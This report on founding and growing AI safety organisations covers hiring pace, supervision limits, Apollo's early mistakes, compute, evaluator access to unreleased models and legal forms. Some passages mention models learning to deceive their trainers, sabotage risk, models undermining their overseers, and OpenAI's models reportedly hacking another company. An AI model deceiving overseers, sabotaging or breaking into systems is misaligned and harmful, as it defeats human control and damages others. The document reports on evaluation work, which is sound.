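In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989), Dierickx and Cool distinguish what a firm can buy from what it has to build up. A firm can buy machines and hire staff, but it has to earn its customers' trust and teach people its own ways of working. They compare research know-how to the water in a bathtub, where spending is the tap and knowledge going out of date is the leak. A manager can increase spending at any moment, but know-how takes time to accumulate.

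They also argue that rushing wastes money. A firm that spends twice as much on research for half as long usually learns less, an effect they call "time compression diseconomies". An MBA student may likewise learn less in one year than in two, even with twice as much of everything except time. An AI safety team would have this problem if it hired 12 people in January instead of one a month. Its leads would have to train everyone at once and could not use what they learned from the first few hires when choosing the rest.

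The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organisations fail more often than old ones, which he called the "liability of newness". *“The liability of newness” revisited* (Yang and Aldrich, 2017) summarises his reasons. The staff are often strangers, they have no routines for working together or settled way of rewarding good work, and they have to find money and equipment quickly. Another reason, quoted in *Liability of Newness*, is that people in new kinds of organisation have to invent their roles as well as learn them. The first civil servants who tested unreleased AI models, for example, had no predecessors to ask.

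Fast growth brings some of these problems back. If a three-year-old team doubles in a year, at least half its staff will be new, and most of the newcomers won't have worked together before.

Most studies of Stinchcombe's idea used lists of registered firms, so they missed firms that failed before registering. Yang and Aldrich used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people who were just starting a business, then recorded what they did and when. Early failure was much more common than previous research had found. Only a few of the founders' starting advantages reduced the risk. It mattered more whether they later raised more money, set up routines and got outsiders to recognise the business. The link may exist because founders work harder on a business that is going well, although it held after Yang and Aldrich allowed for financial performance. These were also ordinary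 businesses, so the study is only weak evidence about research groups. Still, it suggests that a strong founding team and a large first grant may not be enough to keep a new organisation going.

### Adding people to late work

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM, explains in *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1974) why extra staff can slow a project down. In his example, three programmers have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. With nine person-months of work left and two months to do it, their manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people do the planned work. At the end of that month, five trained people have seven person-months of work left and one month to do it.

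Brooks concludes that the project will be just as late as if nobody had joined, though his figures don't quite show this. Five people would need another 1.4 months and finish before the middle of the fifth month, while the original three would have finished at the end of it. Brooks thinks the difference disappears because the team has to divide the work up again, throw some of it away and do more testing. This extra work would have to take about three person-months to cancel the gain. That is plausible for a large program whose parts all depend on each other, but it won't be true of every project. Brooks himself introduced his law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", as an outrageous oversimplification.

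Communication also takes more time as a team grows. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so Apollo's growth from seven people to 15 raised the number of pairs from 21 to 105. Few organisations need every pair to talk. If the 15 people work in three teams of five, and only the team leaders talk across teams, 33 pairs have to keep in touch.

Brooks's law applies best to work with a deadline. A safety team that has ten days to test a model before its release would gain little from five new colleagues on day three. A team with two years to develop a new kind of test has time to train new people and benefit from their work.

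### Does haste really do harm?

Researchers have tested these ideas mainly in other industries, and the results are mixed. The most relevant evidence comes from British fertility clinics, where several kinds of specialist have to learn to work together and the success rate is easy to measure. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that the clinics that grew fastest improved their success rates more slowly as they gained experience. The slowdown was larger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases, and smaller at those that employed somebody to coordinate the specialists. The clinics chose their own pace, so the fast-growing ones may have differed in other ways too. Still, AI safety research is more like treating complex cases than simple ones, so the result is a reason for concern about plans to triple a team in a year.

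Oil and gas companies seem to have the opposite problem. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated how costs varied with speed in 459 investment projects between 1997 and 2010. About 88% of the projects would have cost less if the companies had finished them faster, by an average of $6.3 million for each month saved, and the other 12% would have cost more. Many of the companies were just slow, rather than carefully trading speed against cost.

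A founder can probably hurry some parts of building a research organisation safely. Nobody learns anything useful while waiting for a contract or a visa, and AISI lost nothing obvious when the civil service regulator let it skip some of the usual hiring steps. Hurrying the training of researchers is riskier, because they need to see how earlier experiments turned out.

*On the Strategic Accumulation of Intangible Assets* (Knott, Bryce and Posen, 2003) suggests that a newcomer can catch up with an established organisation, even when know-how has to be built up over time. The study estimated how pharmaceutical firms accumulated stocks of intangible assets such as know-how, how much those stocks contributed to what the firms produced, and whether they kept rivals out. The stocks stopped growing "rather quickly", so a new firm could catch up by investing as much as an established one until its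 own stock levelled off.

The leak in the bathtub explains how this can happen. Suppose a firm adds the same amount of know-how every year and a fraction d of its stock goes out of date. The stock levels off when the leak equals the inflow. A newcomer that invests at the same rate has reached a share of 1 − (1 − d)^t of that level after t years. If a fifth of the know-how goes out of date each year, the newcomer is about halfway there after three years. If half of it does, the newcomer has reached 88% by then. (These rates are invented, and don't come from the pharmaceutical study.)

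This is encouraging for new AI safety organisations because much of the field's know-how quickly goes out of date. METR's early test tasks are already too easy for the best models, so a new testing group would not have to repeat everything METR has done since 2022. The study is evidence against a permanent lead for older organisations, but it doesn't show that a newcomer could catch up in half the time by spending twice as much.

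A large team can be a problem even if it grew slowly, though researchers have disagreed about this. Several studies of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, found that each person got less done in larger teams, while others found the reverse. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, suspected that careless selection of projects explained the disagreement. They chose 201 active projects from ten size bands, with more than 100,000 developers in all, and measured output in eight ways. Individual output fell as teams grew. Changes in who worked with whom could explain the fall, and less careful methods could make it look like a rise. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated three influential software studies with four different data-extraction tools. Some of the numbers changed substantially, but the negative link between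 team size and productivity held.

GitHub teams are only loosely comparable to a salaried research group, because Gote and colleagues counted anyone who had contributed code in the previous 42 weeks as a team member. The finding about who works with whom is probably more useful to a founder than the finding about team size, since a director can reorganise a team without shrinking it.

### A worked example

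The following numbers are an illustration, and no AI safety organisation has published data that would replace them. Suppose a team has S research leads and each can supervise m newcomers. Its useful size is at most

S(1 + m)

Four leads who each supervise three newcomers make a team of 16. If the team hires a seventeenth person, nobody will have time to supervise them properly.

Now suppose newcomers need two years to become leads, and a fifth of the staff leave each year. That is a reasonable guess, since Brooks quotes an MIT computer scientist who told managers of long software projects to expect 20% turnover. After a year, the team has on average 3.2 leads and 9.6 newcomers left. Those leads can't supervise any more newcomers, so the team can't replace the people it lost, however much money it has, and it shrinks from 16 people to about 13.

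The number of people the team has room for in the second year depends on how many newcomers learn to lead. If all those who stay become leads, the team has about ten leads and room for 41 people. If only one in four becomes a lead and the rest still need supervision, the team has between four and five leads and room for 18 people.

The director could also hire two experienced leads from elsewhere at the end of the first year.

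| Most people the team can usefully employ | Four leads at the start | Four leads, and two more hired after a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 | 16 |
| After one year | 13 | 21 |
| After two years, if one newcomer in four becomes a lead | 18 | 24 |
| After two years, if every newcomer becomes a lead | 41 | 47 |

The two extra leads let the team grow by eight people immediately, including the leads themselves. The proportional benefit is largest when newcomers develop slowly, which is also when experienced leads are hardest to find.

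The team can survive with fairly poor training. About eight of its 12 original newcomers are still there after two years, and only one or two of them have to become leads to keep the number of leads at four. A team that wants to keep growing needs to turn many more of its newcomers into leads.

The least certain number is m, the number of people one lead can supervise. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo thought many people could run an agenda for three to ten others. If ten is right, an organisation with the same four leads can employ 44 people, and supervision is hardly a problem in the first few years. The true figure surely depends on the work, since a lead can supervise many people running similar tests but far fewer who are each trying to invent a new method.

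The example is a simple version of an argument by the economist Edith Penrose, who thought that a firm's existing managers limit its growth because they have to train the new ones. *Acquisitive and organic growth in Penrose's theory* (Lucini Paioni et al., 2026) reports that researchers now expect this limit to vary with circumstances. Many of them think a firm can get round it by buying another firm, because it also gets that firm's experienced managers. AI safety groups rarely buy each other, but Resolution did something similar when it drew its founders from two existing teams.

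### What went wrong at Apollo

Apollo got new staff working much faster than the month Brooks allowed for training. But they were joining existing projects, and Apollo's troubles in its first year came mostly from how it chose and managed those projects.

For its first six months, Apollo Research shared none of its interpretability research because it feared that publication would help others build more capable AI. It later wrote that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected, though it was still unsure whether the decision had been wrong given what it knew at the time.

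Apollo also took on too much at once. Its interpretability team tried to develop a new theory of what happens inside models, and a method based on it, in about nine months. The researchers could not easily check the parts separately, so they waited a long time to learn whether the whole worked. They also moved on to large models before they were sure of their results on small ones. The project's results were mostly negative, although Apollo still thought the theory useful.

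Another project aimed to show, from start to finish, how a model trained only on the outcomes of its actions could learn to deceive its trainers. Apollo knew the project was ambitious, but it proved much larger than expected, and the researchers cut it down to a small part of the original question.

Apollo had no official advisers for its first nine months. It talked to experts informally, but later decided this was a mistake, because people with a defined role give more detailed criticism. By April 2024 it was meeting regularly with three advisers: Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo.

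At 18 months, Apollo Research reported that it had dealt with most of these problems. It was sharing work earlier, which it had found helpful, and had regular calls with its advisers. It had also reduced the scope of its projects, though it says this did not make them less ambitious. Its leaders still spent a lot of time raising money, which left them less time for research and management.

This is Apollo's own account, in a document that asks for donations, but some details support it. The interpretability team had started on a new method and was taking roughly the opposite approach from the first time. It had spent six months trying the method on very small models built to test particular design choices, and had also looked for flaws in its own theoretical assumptions.

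The faults took most of a year to notice and perhaps six months to correct. More junior staff would not have helped with any of them. Apollo had people who could supervise newcomers, but for nine months nobody had the job of criticising the supervisors. A founder who counts only research leads may overlook this need, which a few senior advisers could meet at much lower cost than a few senior employees.

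### What research culture consists of

Good research culture, which people in the field often mention without defining, consists mostly of habits about which problems to take on, when to give up on them, how to criticise colleagues' work and when to write up results. Apollo's difficulties in its first year involved all four.

Choosing problems is hard even for a small group with no newcomers to train. *How we spent our first two weeks* describes a new team that kept many project ideas open so that quick experiments could show which were practical. The team later thought it had kept too many open for too long and run too few experiments. It settled on checking AI systems by monitoring the systems' written reasoning, but was still unsure how to divide its time between discussing ideas and trying them. Two weeks is a short time to judge a team by, and this one noticed the problem quickly.

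Giving up on a project is harder, because the people who know most about a failing project are usually the ones who proposed it. Google DeepMind's safety team gave up on sparse autoencoders, but a new organisation may find this more difficult, since it has promised a funder particular results and may have only two or three projects. Starting with a small experiment and agreeing on a date to decide whether to continue would make the decision less painful.

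Outsiders can criticise only what they can read, as Apollo learned from its six months of silence. Writing also helps newcomers, who can learn from a good record of a failed project why the team abandoned it. Without one, they have to ask someone who was there, and that person may have left.

Some teams try to establish these habits before staff arrive. Erin Robertson planned the culture of Arcadia Impact's new alignment team before its researchers joined, as she and Andrew Draganov describe in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*. She borrowed heavily from LASR Labs, the training programme she had helped run for several years. Arcadia therefore started with something close to a tested routine, although a 12-week programme doesn't have to deal with pay rises, promotions or projects that drag on for two years.

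Apollo shows applicants a written description of its values, which lists truth-seeking, results and solving problems together. Several applicants have said that this clear description prompted them to apply. It may help attract people who like working that way. But many organisations claim to value the truth, and a better sign that they do is whether a junior researcher can get a senior researcher's project stopped.

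Dierickx and Cool point out that even a firm with a valuable asset may not know exactly how it acquired it, which is a reason to expect only partial success from copying. A founder can copy another group's weekly meeting without knowing whether the meeting contributed to the group's good results.

### What operations staff and managers take off researchers

Charles Portman, a manager at the British computer company ICL, found that his programming teams took about twice as long as they had estimated. Brooks reports that Portman asked them to keep daily logs and learned that they spent only half the working week on programming, which explained the whole error. The other half of the week went on meetings, paperwork, broken machines, small urgent jobs and sickness.

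Operations staff can give researchers some of that time back by running payroll, arranging visas, checking contracts, finding offices and keeping the accounts. If eight researchers spend half their time on research, and an operations manager frees another tenth of each researcher's week for it, they do a fifth more research, as much as 1.6 extra researchers would add. No one has measured this for an AI safety group, but the saving doesn't have to be very large to justify the manager's salary.

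Arcadia's team needed this kind of help within months. Draganov had joined to help write a grant application, but he took on other work as it came up and ended up as both research lead and programme manager. By June 2026 the team of eight was advertising for a senior generalist to help build and run it, and it also wanted a second person to handle daily operations and get the research to people who could use it. Apollo did not advertise for its first full-time legal specialist until late 2025, two and a half years after its launch, when it already worked in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

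Managers have a different job, which is to keep track of who is doing what, notice when one project is waiting for another, and deal with problems between colleagues. Without them, the founder has to coordinate everything, which may work for five people but not for 20. The evidence from the fertility clinics suggests that managers matter most when a team is growing fast, since growth did less harm to the clinics that had a coordinator.

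In the worked example, a good manager might free enough of the leads' time for each to supervise four newcomers instead of three. That would raise the limit from 16 people to 20, as much as adding a fifth lead would. The manager has to know enough about research to tell whether a project is stuck or just slow, which an ordinary operations manager cannot do.

Founders tend to fill the most visible gap, which in a research organisation usually means hiring another researcher. But if the founder is the best researcher and spends half the week on administration, an administrator may add more research than any other hire the organisation could afford.

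### Should funders have let organisations grow faster?

Some people in AI safety have long worried that fast growth would lower the quality of the field. An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement for this reason. If many people join who don't understand the problem well, they may crowd out better work, and later recruits may learn from them.

Ryan Kidd of MATS argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that this caution did harm, because funders held back the growth of new organisations, sometimes on purpose, and this discouraged people from founding them. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. In his view, growth needn't lower average quality, because later selection stages can turn away weak candidates and most able people don't yet work on AI safety. Even if it did, he expects the field would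 achieve more in total. Kidd's own programme would benefit from faster growth.

A commenter replied that AI companies can choose staff more easily because they need to care less about people's motives. A company that sells software can put up with an engineer who only wants the salary, but a safety organisation takes a bigger risk with such a person, who might leave for a company or steer the work towards whatever impresses employers. Kidd answered that Anthropic also struggles to find people who share its aims, especially for its safety teams, and that most new safety organisations could not do much damage.

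They also disagreed about whether MATS itself had got worse as it grew. Kidd said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen consistently. His critic cared little about extra skill in machine learning and found the mentors' ratings most interesting. MATS has found that those ratings are crude and that its coding test hardly predicts them. Kidd is probably right that the fellows have become more skilled, but we can't tell from these figures whether they have become better at choosing what to work on.

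Kidd also reports that applications to be MATS mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications from fellows. If most of these applicants are good, supervisors may be less scarce than employers think. But mentoring somebody for an hour a week over three months is a much smaller commitment than managing them for two years, and applying to be a mentor doesn't show that a person can do either.

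Even if every newcomer who stays becomes a lead, the team in the worked example grows by an average of only 60% a year. For the team to double every year without hiring leads from outside, each lead would have to supervise more than five people. AI companies can grow faster because they hire experienced engineers and managers from the rest of the technology industry. Safety organisations can do this for software and operations, but few people outside the field have led research on whether an AI system is deceiving its users.

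Growth probably first reduces the attention each newcomer gets, even if the recruits are excellent. Funders who worry about quality could ask how many people each lead will supervise and who will criticise the leads, instead of setting a general limit on size. Brooks quotes an estimate from Bell Labs that a large project can grow by about 30% a year before it strains the informal relationships that hold it together. DeepMind's safety team grew somewhat faster than that in 2023 and kept up its output. Apollo grew far faster from a much smaller base, and corrected its worst mistakes within 18 months. A new team whose founders can already lead research can therefore probably double in its first year without much harm, but it should not expect to double again the next year unless it can also hire experienced leads.

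## How does a new organisation get computing power and access to unreleased models?

A team with enough research leads still needs computing power and AI models. Money solves most of the computing problem, since anyone can rent a few chips within days. It helps much less if the team wants to study a model before its release, because only the developer can allow that. The nonprofits that got such access took up to a year and a half to do so.

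### Three different needs

Some research needs chips that the researchers control. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a model, so they need its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Companies that sell access to their best models usually don't release those models' weights. Researchers also need chips for training experiments, such as teaching a model to deceive them and then checking whether their methods detect the deception.

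Most tests of behaviour need only an API, a paid connection to a model running on the developer's computers. Researchers send the model tasks and pay according to how much text it reads and writes. Apollo's 2023 insider-trading demonstration needed only this kind of access.

Answering other questions requires material that companies keep private, such as unreleased models, versions without the usual safeguards, a model's unedited written reasoning, and records of how staff trained and used it. An outsider needs some of this material to warn of a danger before a model is released, or to check a company's account of an incident.

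High-end AI chips rent for a few dollars an hour each. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, running an eight-chip machine continuously for a month costs about $17,000, roughly one researcher's monthly pay. One such machine is enough for a good deal of interpretability work on models whose weights anyone can download. A training experiment that used 512 chips for a month would cost $1.1 million, which few new charities could afford.

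A theft described in METR (2026) suggests how heavily an evaluation organisation can use APIs. In March 2026, thieves stole one of METR's API keys for public models and used about $600,000 of credit in three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use so much that strange errors and rate limits seemed normal, and partly because the developer had given it the credit for free, so it received no bill.

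### Where the computing power comes from

The waits in this table are rough estimates for a small organisation.

| Route | Likely wait | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | Hours or days for a few chips, longer for hundreds | Price |
| A grant that covers computing | Weeks to months | The funder's timetable |
| Free credits from an AI company | Whatever the company decides | The company can stop, and the gift may look like a conflict of interest |
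| A university's shared cluster | Days or weeks with a partner there | Queues, and rules about outsiders |
| A public supercomputer | Weeks to months once it is running | Limits on who can apply and how much they get |

A well-funded organisation such as Resolution can rely mostly on the first two routes. A small charity is more likely to combine several. It can rent one machine, ask a professor to co-author, and use the university's cluster for larger experiments. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, has also lent outside researchers time on its own cluster.

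Public machines take much longer to build. The British government announced in September 2023 that the University of Bristol would host a supercomputer called Isambard-AI. That November it put £225 million into the project and promised AISI priority access. A first phase with 168 chips was running by mid-2024, and the full machine, with 5,448 chips, opened in July 2025. That was 22 months after the announcement, which is quick for a supercomputer, but a research team trying to show results in its first year would need computing power sooner.

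AISI could test unreleased models without the machine, because a developer can run its own model and let testers connect to it. The machine is more useful for research that trains models or studies how they work internally. UK researchers can now apply for time on it through the AI Research Resource, the government's programme for sharing such machines, so a British organisation starting in 2026 can use a machine that AISI had to wait for.

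The US equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since January 2024. Researchers and teachers can apply if they work in the United States at a university, a nonprofit, a government body or a small company with a federal grant. The pilot is therefore open to US safety charities but not British ones. The NSF may change the rules as the pilot becomes permanent. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a new NSF centre will widen researchers' access to computing power.

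The table in the opening section includes a guess that organisations could buy or borrow computing power. The evidence so far mostly supports this, since METR and DeepMind's safety team both complained of a shortage of people, not of chips. The main exception is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had no budget of its own to rent chips elsewhere when the company refused to provide them. A charity with a modest grant had more freedom to rent chips than that team did.

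### Software that a new team no longer has to write

To test an AI agent, researchers need software that gives the model a task and a sealed-off computer to do it on, records every step, stops the run if it goes on too long, and scores the result. METR built its own platform for this, called Vivaria, and Apollo also built its own tools.

In May 2024 the AI Security Institute released its testing platform, Inspect, free for anyone to use. On 13 November, Apollo Research announced that it was adopting Inspect and planned to contribute features. Apollo's existing software already worked, at least well enough to test o1, so it must have expected the switch to save a lot of maintenance. A team starting today saves more, because it never has to build its own platform in the first place. If that would have taken two engineers half a year, Inspect saves a new organisation a year of one engineer's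 time.

A shared platform also makes it easier to exchange tests, such as the deception tests Apollo built for AISI, because nobody has to rewrite them.

Inspect does not supply good questions, though, so a new team would still have to write tasks and pay people to attempt them, as METR did for its time-horizon study. Shared software probably saves months, but not most of the two years that METR and Apollo needed to become regular testers.

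### From an ordinary account to a desk in the building

Outsiders have gained deeper access since 2023, roughly in the order below.

| What outsiders could see or use | Dated examples |
|---|---|
| Released models, through an ordinary interface | Apollo, November 2023 |
| Unreleased models, through an interface | METR by March 2023, AISI by February 2024, Apollo by December 2024, Transluce by April 2025 |
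| Confidential drafts of a company's risk report | METR with Anthropic, October 2025 |
| Internal models, raw reasoning and private answers | METR with four companies, February to March 2026 |
| Internal data and interviews with staff | METR with Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
| A place inside the company | METR at Anthropic from October 2026, Apollo at OpenAI under an agreement announced that November |

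A new organisation can start without any of this by studying models whose weights anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 that involved no company. Such models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so the results are reasonably current, but they cannot be used to warn of what the leading companies are about to release.

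OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The companies made their promises to AISI that June. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, 11 countries and the leading AI companies, now including Meta, agreed to work together on safety testing. All these promises were voluntary.

Outside testers can get several kinds of access before a model's release. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside testers of o3 both early versions and release candidates. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a private questionnaire. But METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what METR published.

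Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release come too late. A company may already have used the model internally for months, and some of the worst accidents could happen then. An outsider who sees only the model also learns little about the company's monitoring or how staff respond to its alarms. Apollo would gain work if companies accepted this argument, but it is a good one, because no check of a finished product would have prevented OpenAI's models from hacking Hugging Face.

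METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) drew on private documents. Anthropic had written an argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage anything important, and it gave METR the drafts with and without redactions. METR could therefore judge the argument and whether the public version left out anything that mattered.

METR's next step was to study four companies in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the companies had the right to approve the final public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. Each company could remove its own confidential information, and until it approved the use of that information, it could drop out without anyone announcing it. METR says it offered this exit because it depends on good relations with the companies. For the same reason,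 it did not argue over every redaction, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly supported nor very relevant.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's largest published study of a single company examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and ran for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal test results, computing use, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly six months of one person's work. METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

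METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

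Anthropic did let an awkward conclusion stand. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust because they cannot see the private data behind it.

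While the study was under way, Anthropic went further and started to give a METR team "employee-like access", according to *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). METR got this access about three and a half years after its first published test of an Anthropic model.

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models in training, in tests and in everyday use at OpenAI try to undermine the people and systems that control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

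The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

- Apollo will receive selected models, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers, along with the computing power for its own tests.
- It will publish two reports, including the questions it was unable to assess.
- OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.
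- Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the access much more restrictive than Altman had described.

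The parallel agreement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* suggests they are right. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December. OpenAI approves each person beforehand and decides on every request for further access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has influence over the company.

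Apollo's pilot is too new to have produced results. The first question will be whether four months is long enough, since an employee who joined OpenAI in November would still be learning where to find things in January.

### What has to exist first

A company that gives outsiders access to its unreleased models risks losing its secrets, so security usually comes before access. Apollo Research published its security rules on 26 July 2023, eight weeks after its launch and long before it reported testing an unreleased model. A new organisation can write such rules in a few weeks, but getting everyone to follow them takes longer, as METR's practice shows.

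METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer gives it an unreleased model, it makes up an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use that name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model produces. New staff go through background checks and a one-to-one training session in which a colleague tries to get secrets out of them. The policy warns about things that a careful person might easily miss:

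- A meeting title can reveal a secret on the screen outside the room.
- Somebody who confirms that METR does not have a certain model helps others work out which ones it does have.
- Staff should not bet on public forecasting sites about subjects where they may have inside knowledge.

METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, and has outside experts test its security at least once a year.

These rules did not prevent the theft in March. A researcher had put some AI agents on a personal server, and a flaw in the program switched off its login check without warning. The attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its key. The separation between projects kept sensitive material out of the attacker's reach, because that researcher had no access to it. In May, financially motivated hackers attacked METR again, possibly to reach unreleased models. During the same period, METR accidentally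 left a way into a database with some sensitive results, but it believes the attackers never found it.

METR then hired a security lead and planned to add a full-time security engineer. By then it had been working with unreleased models for over three years, so developers do not seem to have required a specialist from the start. A founder should probably not wait that long now, because attackers are more active and AI agents help them search for mistakes. Evaluators also hold more valuable information than they did in 2023. METR counts details of how companies train their models among the most sensitive information it holds.

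Conflict-of-interest rules seem to have come later. Apollo published its own in November 2025, almost a year after its results on o1, though it may have had unpublished ones before then. Anthropic now says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

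The rules matter more as the evaluators become more commercial. A developer whose models Apollo tests could now also be a possible customer for its monitoring software. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before inviting it in. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. METR also takes no payment, and it discloses any conflict of interest it cannot avoid. METR gets free use of models and could pay for some of it if it had to, but it would then run fewer tests.

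The last requirement is a record of fair reporting, which an evaluator can build only by publishing. The record has to assure companies that the evaluator won't exaggerate or leak, and readers that it will publish bad news. METR's staff may not make sweeping comments about a company based on private knowledge, and its policy asks them to support what they say with public information. This reassures developers, but it requires some of the best-informed people outside the companies to say less in public than they know.

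### Does trust explain who gets in?

Evaluators may earn access by behaving well. Apollo fits this explanation best, since its jobs for OpenAI grew steadily bigger. By the end of 2024, Apollo was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and beginning work with Amazon and Microsoft (Apollo Research, 2024). Two years later it had people inside OpenAI. METR's progress at Anthropic looks similar, going from draft documents to internal data to employee-like access.

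Companies promised AISI access to their models because a prime minister asked, before it had any results to judge. METR also got access before it had much of a record, probably because of its founders' reputations.

The agreements of November 2026 are even harder to explain by trust alone. METR was about four years old and Transluce two, and they had very different histories with OpenAI, yet both got a place in the same programme nine weeks after Altman's pledge. OpenAI is unlikely to have come to trust four organisations in the same autumn. More probably, it decided when to make the agreements and chose from organisations that were ready because they already had a good record.

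That decision came after considerable pressure. Anthropic had made its pledge first, the companies had promised in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators, and OpenAI's models had hacked another company that July. Anthropic's other choices suggest that a record in AI safety research is not essential either. It is working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm known mainly for its business services.

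Being trustworthy helps an organisation get access only if companies already have a reason to give it. A government can supply that reason, which is why AISI was promised access so quickly. A charity has to prepare and wait until companies have a reason, which may take a long time.

All of these arrangements also depend on the company's continued consent. A developer can refuse a request, redact evidence or decline to renew a pilot, and METR's four-company study allowed a participant to leave without public notice. Under the newer agreements, Apollo and Transluce can at least report what OpenAI withheld from them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

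Developers can withdraw access from any of these evaluators, so it is fair to call model access "borrowed". A new organisation can protect itself by doing much of its research on released and downloadable models, so that its staff still have useful work if a company stops cooperating.

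## What legal form and money does a new organisation need?

A team needs a legal entity that can hold money, make contracts and employ people before it can rent chips or sign a confidentiality agreement with an AI company. It can usually arrange to use another organisation's legal entity within weeks. Apollo Research operated this way for more than two and a half years and did much of its best-known work in that time. Money is the harder problem, because a team that can pay its staff for only nine more months will struggle to hire anyone who already has a good job.

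### The main routes

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, publishes waiting times for new American charities. The other times in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | Time to first payroll | Main costs | Control given up | Who will fund it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project under a fiscal sponsor | Weeks, once the sponsor agrees | A fee of roughly 3% to 14% of the budget, or more | The sponsor employs the staff and holds the money | Most donors to charities |
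| Team inside a host organisation | Days or weeks, once there is a grant | A share of the host's overheads | The host can redirect or close the team | The host's funders, and most others |
| New US charity, or 501(c)(3) | Six months or more, if funders insist on approval first | $600 to apply, plus legal and accounting help | The board can dismiss the founders | Most donors, after approval |
| UK charity | Several months | Free to register, plus legal and accounting help | Trustees, usually unpaid, have the final say | British donors, and American ones after extra checks |
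| UK company | A few weeks | A small registration fee | Little, until it sells shares | Customers, investors and some grantmakers |
| Public benefit corporation | A few weeks | A few hundred dollars in Delaware, plus lawyers | Investors get shares and often board seats | Investors, customers and a few donors |

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives donations and employs staff on behalf of a project without charitable status of its own. The arrangement usually works like this:

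1. The founders apply, normally with a grant agreed or in sight, because the sponsor does not fund them.
2. If the sponsor accepts, the project legally becomes part of it. At Ashgro, one such sponsor, the project's leader becomes an Ashgro employee.
3. Donors pay the sponsor, which takes its fee and holds the rest for the project.
4. The sponsor runs the payroll and handles tax, contracts and visas. The founders still make the decisions, but the sponsor oversees how they use the money.

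The sponsor's charitable status matters because some private foundations and similar funds give only to approved public charities. Rethink Priorities is a research charity that also sponsors other groups, including Apollo until 2026. Its *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* describes the benefit of sponsorship as "instant infrastructure", but says that projects lose some flexibility because they have to follow another organisation's policies.

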